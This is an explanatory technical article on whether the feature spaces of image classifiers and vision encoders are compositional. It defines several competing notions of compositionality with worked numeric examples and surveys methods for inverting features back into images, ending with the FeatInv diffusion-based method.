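# Is the feature space of image classifiers compositional? What inverted images show about how concepts combine

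## What is the feature space of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "traffic light". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which process the picture in a series of arithmetic steps called layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights learned from examples, and passes a new set of numbers to the next layer. The numbers a layer puts out are called its activations, or features. The feature space of a layer is the space of all activation values it can take, and each picture gives one point in that space.

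An image classifier's label reveals little about how the network arrived at it. A classifier that returns "goldfinch" for a photo of a goldfinch on a thistle may have computed separate features for yellow feathers and thistles, or it may have matched the whole scene to something like a template. If the feature space is compositional, meaning roughly that the features of a whole are a readable combination of the features of its parts, then it should be possible to find the bird and the thistle separately in the image's features. Whether this is possible is an open question.

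### One picture through ResNet-50

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that is still a standard test subject. The paper's networks were trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Each picture enters the network as a crop of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel.

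Most of the layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so each filter produces one grid of numbers. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters and moves two pixels at a time, so it produces 64 grids of 112 × 112. Stacked together, these grids give each position a vector of 64 numbers. Each coordinate of that vector is called a channel (many papers write "unit" or "neuron"), and the whole stack is called a feature map.

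Sixteen blocks of three convolutions follow, in four stages. At the end of each block the network adds the block's input back onto its output, which is the "residual" connection in the paper's title, and then replaces every negative number with zero, an operation known as ReLU. From stage to stage the grid shrinks and the number of channels grows:

| Point in ResNet-50 | Positions | Channels | Numbers in total |
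|---|---|---|---|
| Input picture | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Stage 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| Stage 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| Stage 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Stage 4 (final feature map) | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Pooled feature vector | 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Class scores | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each of the 49 positions in the final map corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, but its 2,048 numbers depend on much more than that patch. The region of the picture that can influence a position is called its receptive field. Receptive fields tend to be broad in deep networks (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025, *FeatInv*).

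The network then averages each channel over all 49 positions to produce a single pooled feature vector, which loses much of the information about layout. Shuffling the 49 vectors of the final map would not change the pooled vector, so any layout information it retains must already be inside the individual vectors. A last layer, the linear readout, turns the pooled vector into 1,000 class scores, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

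### Channels, directions and angles

Suppose a layer had three channels instead of 2,048, and a picture had the pooled features u = (2, 1, 2). Reading a channel means picking out one coordinate, so reading the first channel of u gives 2.

A channel is a direction that points along one axis, such as (1, 0, 0), but a direction can also mix channels. For example, d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a vector of length 1 that mixes the first two. The value of u along d is their dot product, which is found by multiplying the coordinates pairwise and adding the products: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.

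A subspace consists of all the vectors one can build from a few directions. For instance, the vectors with zero in the third place form a plane, and u splits into a part inside the plane, (2, 1, 0), and a remainder, (0, 0, 2). Researchers have looked for concepts (human-recognisable properties or parts, like *red* or *wheel*) in a network's single channels, directions and subspaces.

Researchers usually compare two pictures by the angle between their feature vectors. If a second picture has the features v = (1, 2, 2), the dot product of u and v is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both vectors have length 3, so their cosine similarity is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the result, so doubling u to (4, 2, 4) doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine at 0.89. Because ReLU leaves no negative numbers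 in ResNet-50's final features, two of its feature vectors can never have a cosine below 0. Vectors from a network without that last ReLU can, so the same cosine need not mean the same degree of likeness in two networks.

### What the class score does and does not show

The readout is nothing more than a set of dot products. For each class it holds one weight per channel, and the score of the class is

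score = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈F₂₀₄₈ + b,

where F₁ to F₂₀₄₈ are the pooled features and b is a constant. In the three-channel example, let "bird" have the weights (1, 0, 2) and "boat" the weights (2, 1, −0.5), with no constants. Then u scores 6 for bird and 4 for boat, and softmax turns those scores into about 88% and 12%.

The formula doesn't show that the network adds up evidence from parts such as beaks and wings. Suppose we replace the first two channels of u with their sum and their difference, which turns (2, 1, 2) into (3, 1, 2), and change the bird weights to (0.5, 0.5, 2) to match. The score is still 1.5 + 0.5 + 4 = 6. The same works for any invertible remixing of the channels, so the score is a weighted sum in infinitely many coordinate systems, and at most a few of them could line up with beaks and wings. If a network's last layer had exactly 1,000 channels, each active only for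 pictures of one class, its scores would also be weighted sums, even though its features would not represent parts at all.

The readout maps 2,048 numbers to 1,000 scores, so the pooled features can change along at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any score. The features may therefore contain information about a picture that does not affect its label.

The score can also be split by place. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) pointed out that pooling and readout are both sums, so one can apply the class weights at each position of the final map first and then add up the positions. The contributions of the positions to the class score form a coarse heat map. For "barbell" the map lights up on the plates, and for "briard", a breed of dog, on the head. The researchers used such maps to draw boxes around objects with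 a modified version of GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. Although it had learned from labels alone, its error rate was 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, another older network, which had learned from hand-drawn boxes.

So the final map holds usable information about where things are, but its descriptions of different places aren't independent of each other. *Toward Learning a Compositional Visual Representation* (2017), by the AI company Vicarious, demonstrates this in the company's own experiments with VGG, also a convolutional network. As a coffee mug moved closer to an airliner in the picture, the activations inside the airliner's outline changed, although the airliner stayed the same.

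### How newer networks differ

Inversion experiments often use ConvNeXt and SwinV2 alongside ResNet-50. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) developed ConvNeXt by making one change at a time to a ResNet, such as enlarging its filters or using fewer nonlinear steps. Before changing the architecture, they modernised the training, which raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. The finished ConvNeXt of similar size reached 82.0%, so nearly half of the gain came from training. Comparing the feature spaces of an old ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt therefore means comparing two training recipes as well as two designs.

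ConvNeXt drops the ReLU at the end of each block, so its features can be negative. It also adds layer normalisation between pooling and readout, which shifts and rescales the pooled vector to a standard average and spread. The score is a weighted sum of these rescaled features. The scale factor depends on the whole picture, so each position's contribution depends slightly on all the others.

SwinV2 is a transformer, so it uses attention instead of convolution. In an attention layer, every position computes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on their content. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the original vision transformer, ViT. ViT cuts an image into patches of, say, 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a vector, called a token. A 224 × 224 image gives a grid of 196 tokens. The grid stays this size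 throughout the network, and every token can draw on every other in every layer. ViT also adds a class token, which corresponds to no patch. The final state of this token represents the image, and the readout uses only that. ViT has no pooled map, so the method of splitting the score by position doesn't apply.

Swin sits in between. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which attention operates inside small windows whose borders shift from layer to layer, and the grid shrinks in stages to 7 × 7, as in ResNet-50. It ends with average pooling and a linear readout, which the paper found to be as accurate as using a class token. According to *Relaxed Attention for Transformer Models* (2022), Swin normalises before it averages and applies the readout last. Because it normalises each position separately before averaging, its score splits exactly into contributions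 from each position. SwinV2, described in *Swin Transformer V2* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021), keeps the overall plan but normalises each block's output before adding it to the running total. In large versions of the original design, activations had grown so much with depth that they were ten thousand times larger in some layers than in others.

The grids also vary with the size of the input. For example, *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff, 2026) uses final maps of 9 × 9 positions for ConvNeXt and 12 × 12 for SwinV2, each with 1,024 channels.

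### Classifiers and encoders

The versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and SwinV2 discussed so far are supervised classifiers, whose training adjusts every layer so that the readout predicts the correct labels. Much of the evidence about compositional features comes instead from encoders, which learn their features from another task and classify only once someone adds a readout.

The best-known encoder is CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Training raised the cosine similarity between each picture and its own text and lowered it for mismatched pairs. To classify, one feeds the class names through the text network and uses the resulting vectors as the weights of a linear readout. CLIP matched the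 ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 this way, without using any of ImageNet's training pictures. Some CLIP image networks are modified ResNets, so the label "encoder" describes how a model was trained rather than its architecture.

SigLIP is a close relative of CLIP. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced CLIP's comparison across a whole batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each picture-text pair. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes SigLIP's score as a dot product too, scaled and shifted by a learned constant. The constant is the same for all classes, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. The two models condense a picture into one vector differently. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) explains that CLIP's class token passes through all the transformer layers, while SigLIP gathers its vector in an extra attention layer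 after the last one.

DINOv3 learns from pictures without labels or captions. Its readout is usually a linear probe, a single linear layer trained on labelled pictures while the encoder stays frozen. Its developers released an ImageNet readout only for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, so *CanViT* (2026) supplied probes for the five smaller ones. Probes can also read out each patch instead of giving one label for the whole picture, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports that such probes recover object categories and relative depth.

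The distinction matters because the training task affects which images the features must separate. Training on ImageNet doesn't reward a classifier for separating a red car from a blue one if both are labelled "sports car", whereas CLIP's training does, because its texts include phrases like "a red car". Compositional structure in CLIP's features is therefore weak evidence that ResNet-50's features have it too.

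### Turning features back into pictures

A list of 2,048 numbers is meaningless to a human reader. Inversion is one way to make it interpretable, by producing an image from given features. The network only turns images into features, and many different images can produce the same features, so an inversion method has to choose among them. Neukirch and colleagues trained an image generator to turn a classifier's final feature map into a natural-looking photograph with similar features. They tested it on 10,000 ImageNet images. When it started from ResNet-50's 7 × 7 map, the classifier's top label for the original image was among its top five for the reconstruction 87% of the time. When it started from only the pooled vector, this fell to 47%, which gives some idea of how much information the averaging step discards.

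Inversion can test compositionality by showing whether changing or splitting an image's features changes or splits the recovered image in the same way. Neukirch and colleagues ran a test of this kind with pictures of the indigo bunting, a small songbird. They divided ConvNeXt's feature space into three subspaces, which they associate with sky and background, with the bird's head and breast, and with branches and leaves. They then reduced one subspace at a time to a quarter of its strength and inverted the result. If the features are compositional in the way the division suggests, weakening the "sky" subspace should change the sky but not the bird.

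## What would make a feature space compositional?

In language, the usual principle of compositionality is that a complex expression gets its meaning from its structure and the meanings of its parts. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) starts from this principle. The word has since spread to other fields, and *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) points out that it often means something different in each. Papers on image features alone use it for at least five properties. A network can have one of these properties and lack another, so it matters which one an experiment tests.

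Pictures of a single coloured shape are enough to distinguish most of these properties. The concepts are colour and shape, and each has a few values, such as red and blue for colour. A combination c lists one value per concept, for example (red, square), and z(c) denotes the features of a picture with that combination.

### Decodable parts

The weakest property is decodability: a linear readout can recover every concept from the features. The readout scores each value j of concept i just as it would score a class, and for every combination the correct value must get the highest score

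w(i, j) · z(c) + b(i, j).

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, call a network "linearly compositional" if it passes this test. The readout must be linear because, as they note, a sufficiently powerful one could memorise the right answer for each feature vector. Any network that never gives two pictures the same features would then pass, and so would the raw pixels.

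Even with linear readouts the test is lenient. Uselis and colleagues prove that k concepts need at least k dimensions, and that k can be enough however many values each concept has. By that count, the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50 could hold 2,048 concepts. Decodability also leaves open how the parts combine. Suppose a layer has two channels and gives four pictures these features:

| | Circle | Square |
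|---|---|---|
| Blue | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Red | (1, 0) | (3, 3) |

The first channel is above 0.5 only for red pictures, and the second only for squares, so both concepts are decodable. But turning a circle into a square adds (0, 1) if the shape is blue and (2, 3) if it is red, so no single vector represents the change from circle to square.

### Features that add up

Additive factorization requires such a step. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, define it for the vectors of encoders like CLIP, but the definition works for any features:

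z(c) = Σ u(i, cᵢ) = u(1, c₁) + u(2, c₂) + …

A feature space is compositional if each value of each concept has one vector u, and the features of a combination are the sum of the vectors for its values. With ten colours and ten shapes, twenty vectors would then determine the features of all 100 combinations, and those 100 feature vectors would span at most 19 dimensions.

Trager and colleagues show that features are additive exactly when the difference between two combinations doesn't depend on the values they share. With two colours and two shapes, this comes down to a single quantity, the interaction:

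z(red, square) − z(red, circle) − z(blue, square) + z(blue, circle).

If the features are additive, then taking the feature vector of the picture with both concepts, subtracting the vectors of the two pictures with one concept each, and adding the vector of the picture with neither gives zero. For the four pictures, the result is (3, 3) − (1, 0) − (0, 1) + (0, 0) = (2, 2), so the features are not additive even though both concepts can be decoded from them.

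One can also ask how far the features are from being additive. According to Trager and colleagues, simple averaging gives the closest additive approximation. The four pictures average (1, 1). The red ones average (2, 1.5), so red contributes (1, 0.5) relative to the overall average, and blue contributes (−1, −0.5). In the same way, square contributes (0.5, 1) and circle (−0.5, −1). The additive prediction for the red square is therefore (1, 1) + (1, 0.5) + (0.5, 1) = (2.5, 2.5) instead of (3, 3). The other three predictions are also off by 0.5 in each channel, so the squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances of the pictures from their overall average add up to 12, which gives

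R² = 1 − 2/12 ≈ 0.83.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because an additive model can fit a small grid fairly well by chance. The four points in a two-by-two grid differ from each other in three independent ways, and an additive model can match two of them, so four random vectors would score 0.67 on average. Random vectors in a ten-by-ten grid would average 0.18. Uselis and colleagues constructed examples in which a linear readout makes no mistakes and R² is anywhere from 0.32 to 0.83.

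Additive features don't guarantee decodability either. If a network's features don't depend on shape, they are perfectly additive, with the same vector for circle and square, but nobody can decode the shape from them. Additivity guarantees decodability only if each concept's steps are linearly independent of the other concepts' steps.

Additivity is useful in practice because it carries over to new combinations. Suppose the red square's features were (0.4, 3) instead of (3, 3). A tilted line would still separate the red pictures from the blue ones, but a readout trained on the other three pictures would put its boundary at 0.5 in the first channel and classify the red square as blue. If the features were additive, the three known pictures would determine the fourth's features as (1, 1), on the red side of the boundary. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional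 Generalization?*, prove a general version for two concepts. If the features are exactly additive and the part vectors are as independent as possible, seeing each value in two combinations is enough to classify all the other combinations. In the ResNet-50 classifiers they trained from scratch, concepts became decodable before the features became strongly additive.

In a 2026 paper, the same team proves a result in the opposite direction. Suppose one trains several linear readouts by gradient descent, each on a different subset of the combinations. Suppose also that every readout is right about all the combinations, including those it never saw, and that they all agree on the probabilities. Uselis and colleagues prove that for two-valued concepts the features must then be additive, with the steps of different concepts at right angles. The proof relies heavily on the requirement that the readouts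 agree, which they call an idealisation. Without it, the features can be as irregular as those of the four pictures.

### Choosing how the parts combine

Addition is only one way to combine parts. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, uses a general composition function, written *, which takes two part vectors and returns the vector of the whole. A network f is compositional if, for every input x with parts a and b,

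f(x) = f(xₐ) * f(x_b).

Real features seldom satisfy this exactly, and there is no picture of "red" alone to feed into the network. Andreas's measure, the tree reconstruction error, handles both problems. The researcher supplies a "tree" that breaks each input into parts and parts of parts, and chooses a composition function and a distance. The researcher then fits the part vectors so that the composed vectors are as close as possible to the network's actual features. The error is the average distance that remains, and it is zero only if the formula holds exactly. For the four pictures, with addition as the composition function and squared distance, the error is 2/4 = 0.5.

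The result depends heavily on the choice of function. If any function is allowed, one can define red * square as (3, 3) and do the same for every other combination. The error is then zero for any features, even random ones. Andreas proves this for every dataset in which each input has its own description, and concludes that one has to restrict the function beforehand.

A less blatant case shows why this is a real difficulty. Let red be (1, 0), let square be (0, 1), and let blue and circle both be (0, 0). Then the rule

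a * b = a + b + 2a₁b₂ (1, 1),

which multiplies the first number of the colour vector by the second number of the shape vector, fits all four pictures perfectly. Is that a discovery about the network or a patch for one awkward picture? Four pictures can't settle it. If one fixed rule of this kind fitted 100 combinations, it would be a substantial finding, and the features would be compositional without being additive.

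Elmoznino and colleagues leave the function open but penalize its complexity. They define compositionality as the ratio K(Z) / K(Z|W), where K(Z) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the features Z, and K(Z|W) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given a description W of each input in discrete symbols. Rich features score well if a short rule can generate them from W, but poorly if they need a lookup table, which makes the program long. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so in practice the score is at best an estimate.

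A low error can also mean that the features contain very little information. A network that maps every picture to the same vector has a tree reconstruction error of zero. In an experiment with coloured digits, Andreas found that the error was low early in training, when the features barely distinguished the inputs, then rose and later fell again. R² avoids part of this problem because it divides the error by the overall spread of the features. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) instead divides the error for the real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones, because some feature spaces are easier to decompose than others regardless of the labels.

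### Weighted sums of concept vectors

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, start from vectors for concepts rather than from the features of single pictures. R(red), for instance, can be the average feature vector of all red pictures. Two concepts a and b compose if

R(a ∪ b) = wₐ R(a) + w_b R(b)

for some positive weights wₐ and w_b, where a ∪ b is the concept of having both properties.

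This resembles additivity but is weaker, because the weights may change from pair to pair. The four pictures satisfy it if we measure everything from their overall average. Red is then (1, 0.5), square is (0.5, 1), and the red square is (2, 2), which is 4/3 of each. The red circle is (0, −1), or 2/3 of red plus 4/3 of circle. Positive weights also exist for the two blue pictures, so all four combinations meet the definition, even though red has twice as much weight in a square as in a circle. If every value had to keep the same weight in all its pairs, we could absorb the weights into the vectors and get additivity again. Conversely, additive features always meet the definition, with all weights equal to 1, as long as every combination counts equally in the averages.

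The definition is demanding in 2,048 dimensions, because the vector for "red square" has to lie in the plane spanned by the vectors for "red" and "square". It would exclude very little in two dimensions, where any two independent vectors span the whole space.

Vectors that detect individual concepts well may not compose in this sense. Stein and colleagues tested concept vectors from the encoder CLIP on computer-generated images of coloured solids. One automatic method found vectors that separated pictures with and without a concept fairly well (0.907 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But when the researchers used the scores for individual concepts to predict combinations, those vectors reached an average precision of only 0.78, compared with 1.00 for simple averages over labelled pictures.

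### What survives a change of coordinates

Like the class scores, additivity survives any invertible remixing of the channels. If one multiplies every feature vector by an invertible matrix A, then

A z(c) = A Σ u(i, cᵢ) = Σ A u(i, cᵢ),

so the new features are again sums, with A u as the new part vectors. The interaction becomes A times the old interaction, and is zero only if it was zero before. Decodability and the weighted sums of Stein and colleagues survive in the same way.

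A change of basis preserves additivity but may not preserve right angles. In an additive version of the example, with the red square at (1, 1), the step from blue to red is (1, 0) and the step from circle to square is (0, 1), so the two are orthogonal. If we replace the first channel with the sum of both channels, the colour step is still (1, 0), but the shape step becomes (1, 1), and the angle between them is 45 degrees. The features are still additive and contain the same information. We therefore can't tell from additivity alone whether to read a feature space channel by channel or in some other basis.

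Scores for partial additivity also depend on the coordinates. Whitening, a common preparation step, rescales the features so that they vary equally in all directions. It raises the R² of the original four pictures from 0.83 to 0.91. In an example by Uselis and colleagues, it lowers R² from 0.813 to 0.509, and in another, whose features contain no information about the second concept, from 0.991 to 0.564. Only a perfect score of 1 stays the same in all coordinates.

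Orthogonality still has some meaning. Gradient descent favours the readout with the widest margin between the classes, measured in the network's own coordinates. The right angles in the theorem of Uselis and colleagues come from maximising this margin, so they describe the features together with a way of training readouts on them. But near-right angles alone are weak evidence that a feature space is compositional. Stein and colleagues prove that concepts of different kinds, such as a colour and a shape, are almost orthogonal even if the vectors for their combinations are independent random draws in a high-dimensional space, which have no additive structure.

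### More than one object

In scenes with several objects, a further question is whether the features of one object depend on its neighbours. Stone, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs*, call a network compositional if

φ(m · X) = p(m) · φ(X).

X is the picture, φ(X) is its feature map, and m is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The operation p shrinks the mask to the size of the feature map. The left side of the equation is the result of erasing everything except the object and then computing the features. The right side is the result of computing the features of the whole picture and then erasing those outside the object. VGG fails this test, as the airliner and coffee mug examples showed.

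No useful network could meet the criterion for every possible mask. A mask might keep a single pixel, and the features at that place could then not depend on any surrounding pixels. Stone and colleagues conclude that φ would have to be the identity map, which copies the picture. They therefore apply the criterion only to chosen units such as whole objects. They also turned it into a training method. One copy of the network receives the full picture, a second copy with the same weights receives one object on a blank background, and the squared difference between the two sides of the equation is added to the training error. Objects on blank backgrounds are unlike an ordinary classifier's training photographs, so when such a classifier is tested, part of the difference may come from the blank area rather than from the missing neighbour.

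The criterion is independent of additivity in colour and shape. A network could meet it and still store each object as an unanalysable whole. But it does imply another kind of sum. If the masks m₁, m₂ and so on divide the picture into separate regions without gaps, and F is the pooled feature vector, then averaging both sides over all positions gives

F(X) = F(m₁ · X) + F(m₂ · X) + …

The pooled features of the scene are the sum of the pooled features of its regions.

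That sum creates a problem for binding, the recording of which properties belong to the same object. At a minimum, binding requires that

F(red circle, blue square) ≠ F(blue circle, red square).

A list of the concepts present is the same for both scenes, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out relations such as which colour goes with which shape. Suppose the pooled features are the sum of the objects' features, each object's features are the sum of its colour and shape features, and position makes no difference. Both scenes then have the features u(red) + u(blue) + u(circle) + u(square), and the pairing is lost. Summing over objects and summing over properties are both called compositionality, and so is preserving the pairing, but here the first two together rule out the third.

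With the original, non-additive features, the two scenes remain distinct. The red circle and blue square add up to (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and the blue circle and red square add up to (0, 0) + (3, 3) = (3, 3). The difference is (2, 2), which is exactly the interaction. So the interaction preserves binding here, even though it counts as an error in a test of additivity. A feature map can avoid this conflict between additivity and binding because it can hold "red" and "circle" at the same position, but direct tests are needed to show whether real networks record the pairing.

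### What an inverted image should show

These properties lead to different predictions about inversion, provided that the inverted image really does have the target features.

Decodability predicts little about how features combine. A linear readout's score for the average of two feature vectors is the average of their scores, so if both source pictures are red, it will also classify every mixture of them as red. If the sources differ, the readout must switch from one value to the other somewhere between them, but decodability doesn't predict what the picture in between looks like or what a part of the features would show by itself.

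Additivity makes much more specific predictions. Subtracting u(red) from the features of a red circle and adding u(blue) should give the features of a blue circle, and the inverted image should show one. This kind of edit fails with the four pictures. Adding the blue pictures' shape step to the red circle gives (1, 1), far from the real red square at (3, 3), and the image prior may largely determine what appears in the inversion. Additivity also implies that averaging the features of a red circle and a blue square gives the same result as averaging those of a blue circle and a red square. Inversion can't recover which pair was mixed, so crossed pairings should appear too, unless the image prior favours one pair.

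If features are additive, removing the shape from the features of a red object should leave red with no particular shape. Trager and colleagues point out that the zero vector has no special meaning in such a space, so one should remove a part by replacing it with the average over its values. The inverted image will still contain a shape, because natural pictures always do and the image prior will supply one. Across repeated inversions, therefore, the colour should stay the same while the shape varies.

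In a compositional feature space, as Stein and colleagues define it, some positive mixture of "red" and "square" should produce a red square, but the proportions are unknown. Failing to produce one with equal weights therefore doesn't show that the space isn't compositional.

By Stone and colleagues' criterion, keeping only the feature vectors inside the airliner's outline should give the airliner as it would look alone, and pasting them into another picture's feature map should add the airliner without changing the rest. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2016) relied on a similar property in *A Backward Pass Through a CNN Using a Generative Model*. They reconstructed single airplanes from VGG's activations for cluttered scenes, subtracting each airplane from the activations before searching for the next. They noted that the quality of their approximation was related to how compositional the network's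 features were.

To test binding, one can take the features of an image of a red circle beside a blue square and invert them many times. If the colours change places in some of the resulting images, and those images match the target features as closely as the others, the features don't record which colour belongs to which shape.

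## How are features turned back into an image?

A network computes features f(x) from an image x. Inverting given features φ ideally means finding a preimage, an image x with f(x) = φ. A network can't simply be run backwards to find one, so researchers have searched for a matching image, trained a second network to predict it, or sampled it from an image generator.

### Searching for a matching image

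Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied search to a close copy of AlexNet. They looked for the image that minimises

‖f(x) − φ‖² / ‖φ‖² + λR(x).

The first term is the squared distance between the image's features and the target, relative to the size of the target. The regulariser R(x) penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. Mahendran and Vedaldi used two penalties, which are the method's only image prior. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, which keeps the values in a normal range. The other adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches.

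The search starts from random noise. At each step, the network computes the features of the current image, and backpropagation calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective. (Training uses backpropagation in the same way for the weights, which stay fixed here.) The search then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. It takes a few hundred of these steps.

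Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the method on 100 photographs and every layer of the network. They measured the error as the distance between the recovered image's features and the target features, divided by the average distance between the features of two test photographs. With the regulariser they judged best for each layer, the error ranged from 8.5% to about 26%. It was lowest for the last layer, the 1,000 class scores, although the images recovered from that layer looked least like the originals. Images recovered from the convolutional layers were fuzzy but recognisable copies of the photograph, whereas those from the last layers showed several flamingos or flamingo parts of different sizes where the original had one flamingo. The 1,000 class scores only loosely constrain some 150,000 pixel values, so an image can easily match the scores without resembling the original. A much weaker regulariser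 gave an even closer match, but the results barely resembled natural images.

### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to predict the image from the features. Training pairs are easy to produce: one passes ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and stores the features. The decoder g learns to minimise

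E ‖x − g(φ)‖²,

the average squared difference between the original pixels and the predicted ones. The error is now a distance between images, whereas the search minimised a distance between features.

The best possible decoder under this objective returns

g(φ) = E[x | f(x) = φ],

which is the average of all natural images with the features φ, weighted by how common they are. Dosovitskiy and Brox call it the expected preimage. Suppose two equally common images have the same features and differ in a single pixel, which is black (0) in one and white (1) in the other. A decoder that always guesses black or always guesses white has an average squared error of 0.5 at that pixel. If it guesses a middle grey (0.5), the error is only 0.25. The same happens at every edge whose exact position the features leave open, and the result is a blurred picture.

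The blur is informative because any detail that stays sharp must be common to most of the preimages. But an average of preimages is usually not a preimage. A network may compute quite different features for a blurred image of a dog than for any of the sharp images averaged to make it.

Each layer needed its own decoder. For the class scores, three fully connected layers expanded the 1,000 numbers into a small grid, and five further layers enlarged the grid to an image of 128 × 128 pixels. Once trained, a decoder took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for the search.

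The two methods gave different results for the late layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi's images from those layers lost colour and position, but Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours and the rough positions of objects even from the class scores. When they recoloured a photo of a red apple green or blue, they could still recover the colour from the scores, and most of the information was in the small scores of classes outside the top five. This may explain the different results, because a search that ends with an error of several per cent can miss such small differences, while a decoder can learn to amplify them.

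Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's to reproduce images. Reconstructions from the fifth convolutional layer were then almost perfect. That layer is therefore large enough to hold nearly all of an image, and the ordinary AlexNet loses much of the detail because it was trained only to predict correct labels.

Image generators have since largely replaced both methods where the aim is a realistic picture. Trained decoders are still used to compare encoders. Allakhverdov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained one on SigLIP features. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* (2026) ranks several encoders by how well a small decoder rebuilds pictures from their features. Encoders with higher spatial resolution did better, as did those trained on image-centred tasks.

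### Sampling from an image generator

A conditional generator takes the features φ and random numbers, and returns one plausible image with roughly those features. Different random numbers give different images, each of which can be sharp. The differences between them give an idea of which aspects of the image the features don't determine.

An early version used BigGAN, a generator that normally turns random numbers and a class label into a picture. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak et al., 2021) replaced the label with a classifier's full list of class scores. It also tested a classifier trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading pixel changes, and the reconstructions from that classifier's scores could pass for the originals at a quick glance.

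Newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. In training, one adds random noise ε to an image x to get a noisy image xₜ, where t is the amount of noise. The model receives xₜ, t and the features φ of the clean image, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, φ)‖²,

where ε̂ is its prediction. To produce an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time.

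This is also a squared error, so each prediction is again an average. At the first step, when xₜ is pure noise, the model's implied estimate of the clean image is the expected preimage, which is as blurred as a decoder's output. But sampling moves only a short way towards that estimate before the next prediction. The partly cleaned image is closer to some preimages than to others, so the next average covers fewer of them, and by the last step the image is sharp.

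Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, conditioned a diffusion model on the pooled features of encoders trained without labels. Such encoders learn to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture. The generated images showed that, contrary to a common belief, the features still contain information about the alterations. Only the output of the projector, a small extra network placed on top of the encoder during training, appeared to lack this information. Diffusion models have also improved inversion in privacy research, where the concern is that features may reveal the pictures behind them. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, report better reconstructions than earlier methods.

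### How FeatInv works

FeatInv, the method Neukirch and colleagues used for the indigo bunting pictures, conditions a diffusion model on the whole feature map. It builds on MiniSD, a 256 × 256 pixel version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. MiniSD's weights stay frozen, which preserves what it learned about natural images.

The features enter through a ControlNet, an add-on that contains trainable copies of parts of the diffusion model. The copies process the features and add their outputs to those of the frozen originals. Some of the connecting layers start with all their weights at zero, so at first the system behaves exactly like MiniSD. Training gradually increases the features' effect on the image.

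The feature map first has to fit the diffusion model's internal grid, which has 32 × 32 positions and 320 channels. That is far more positions and far fewer channels than ResNet-50's final map has. Bilinear upsampling enlarges the map by filling in new positions with weighted averages of the nearest old ones. A small convolutional network then converts the 2,048 channels into 320. MiniSD also takes a text prompt, but FeatInv uses the same one for every picture ("a high-quality, detailed, and professional image"), so the prompt contains no information about what each picture shows.

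Neukirch and colleagues trained the ControlNet for three passes through ImageNet's training set, which took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors. The training objective is the noise prediction error given above, which has no term for the distance between f(x) and φ. A search minimises that distance directly, but FeatInv does not, so one has to check afterwards whether it is small.

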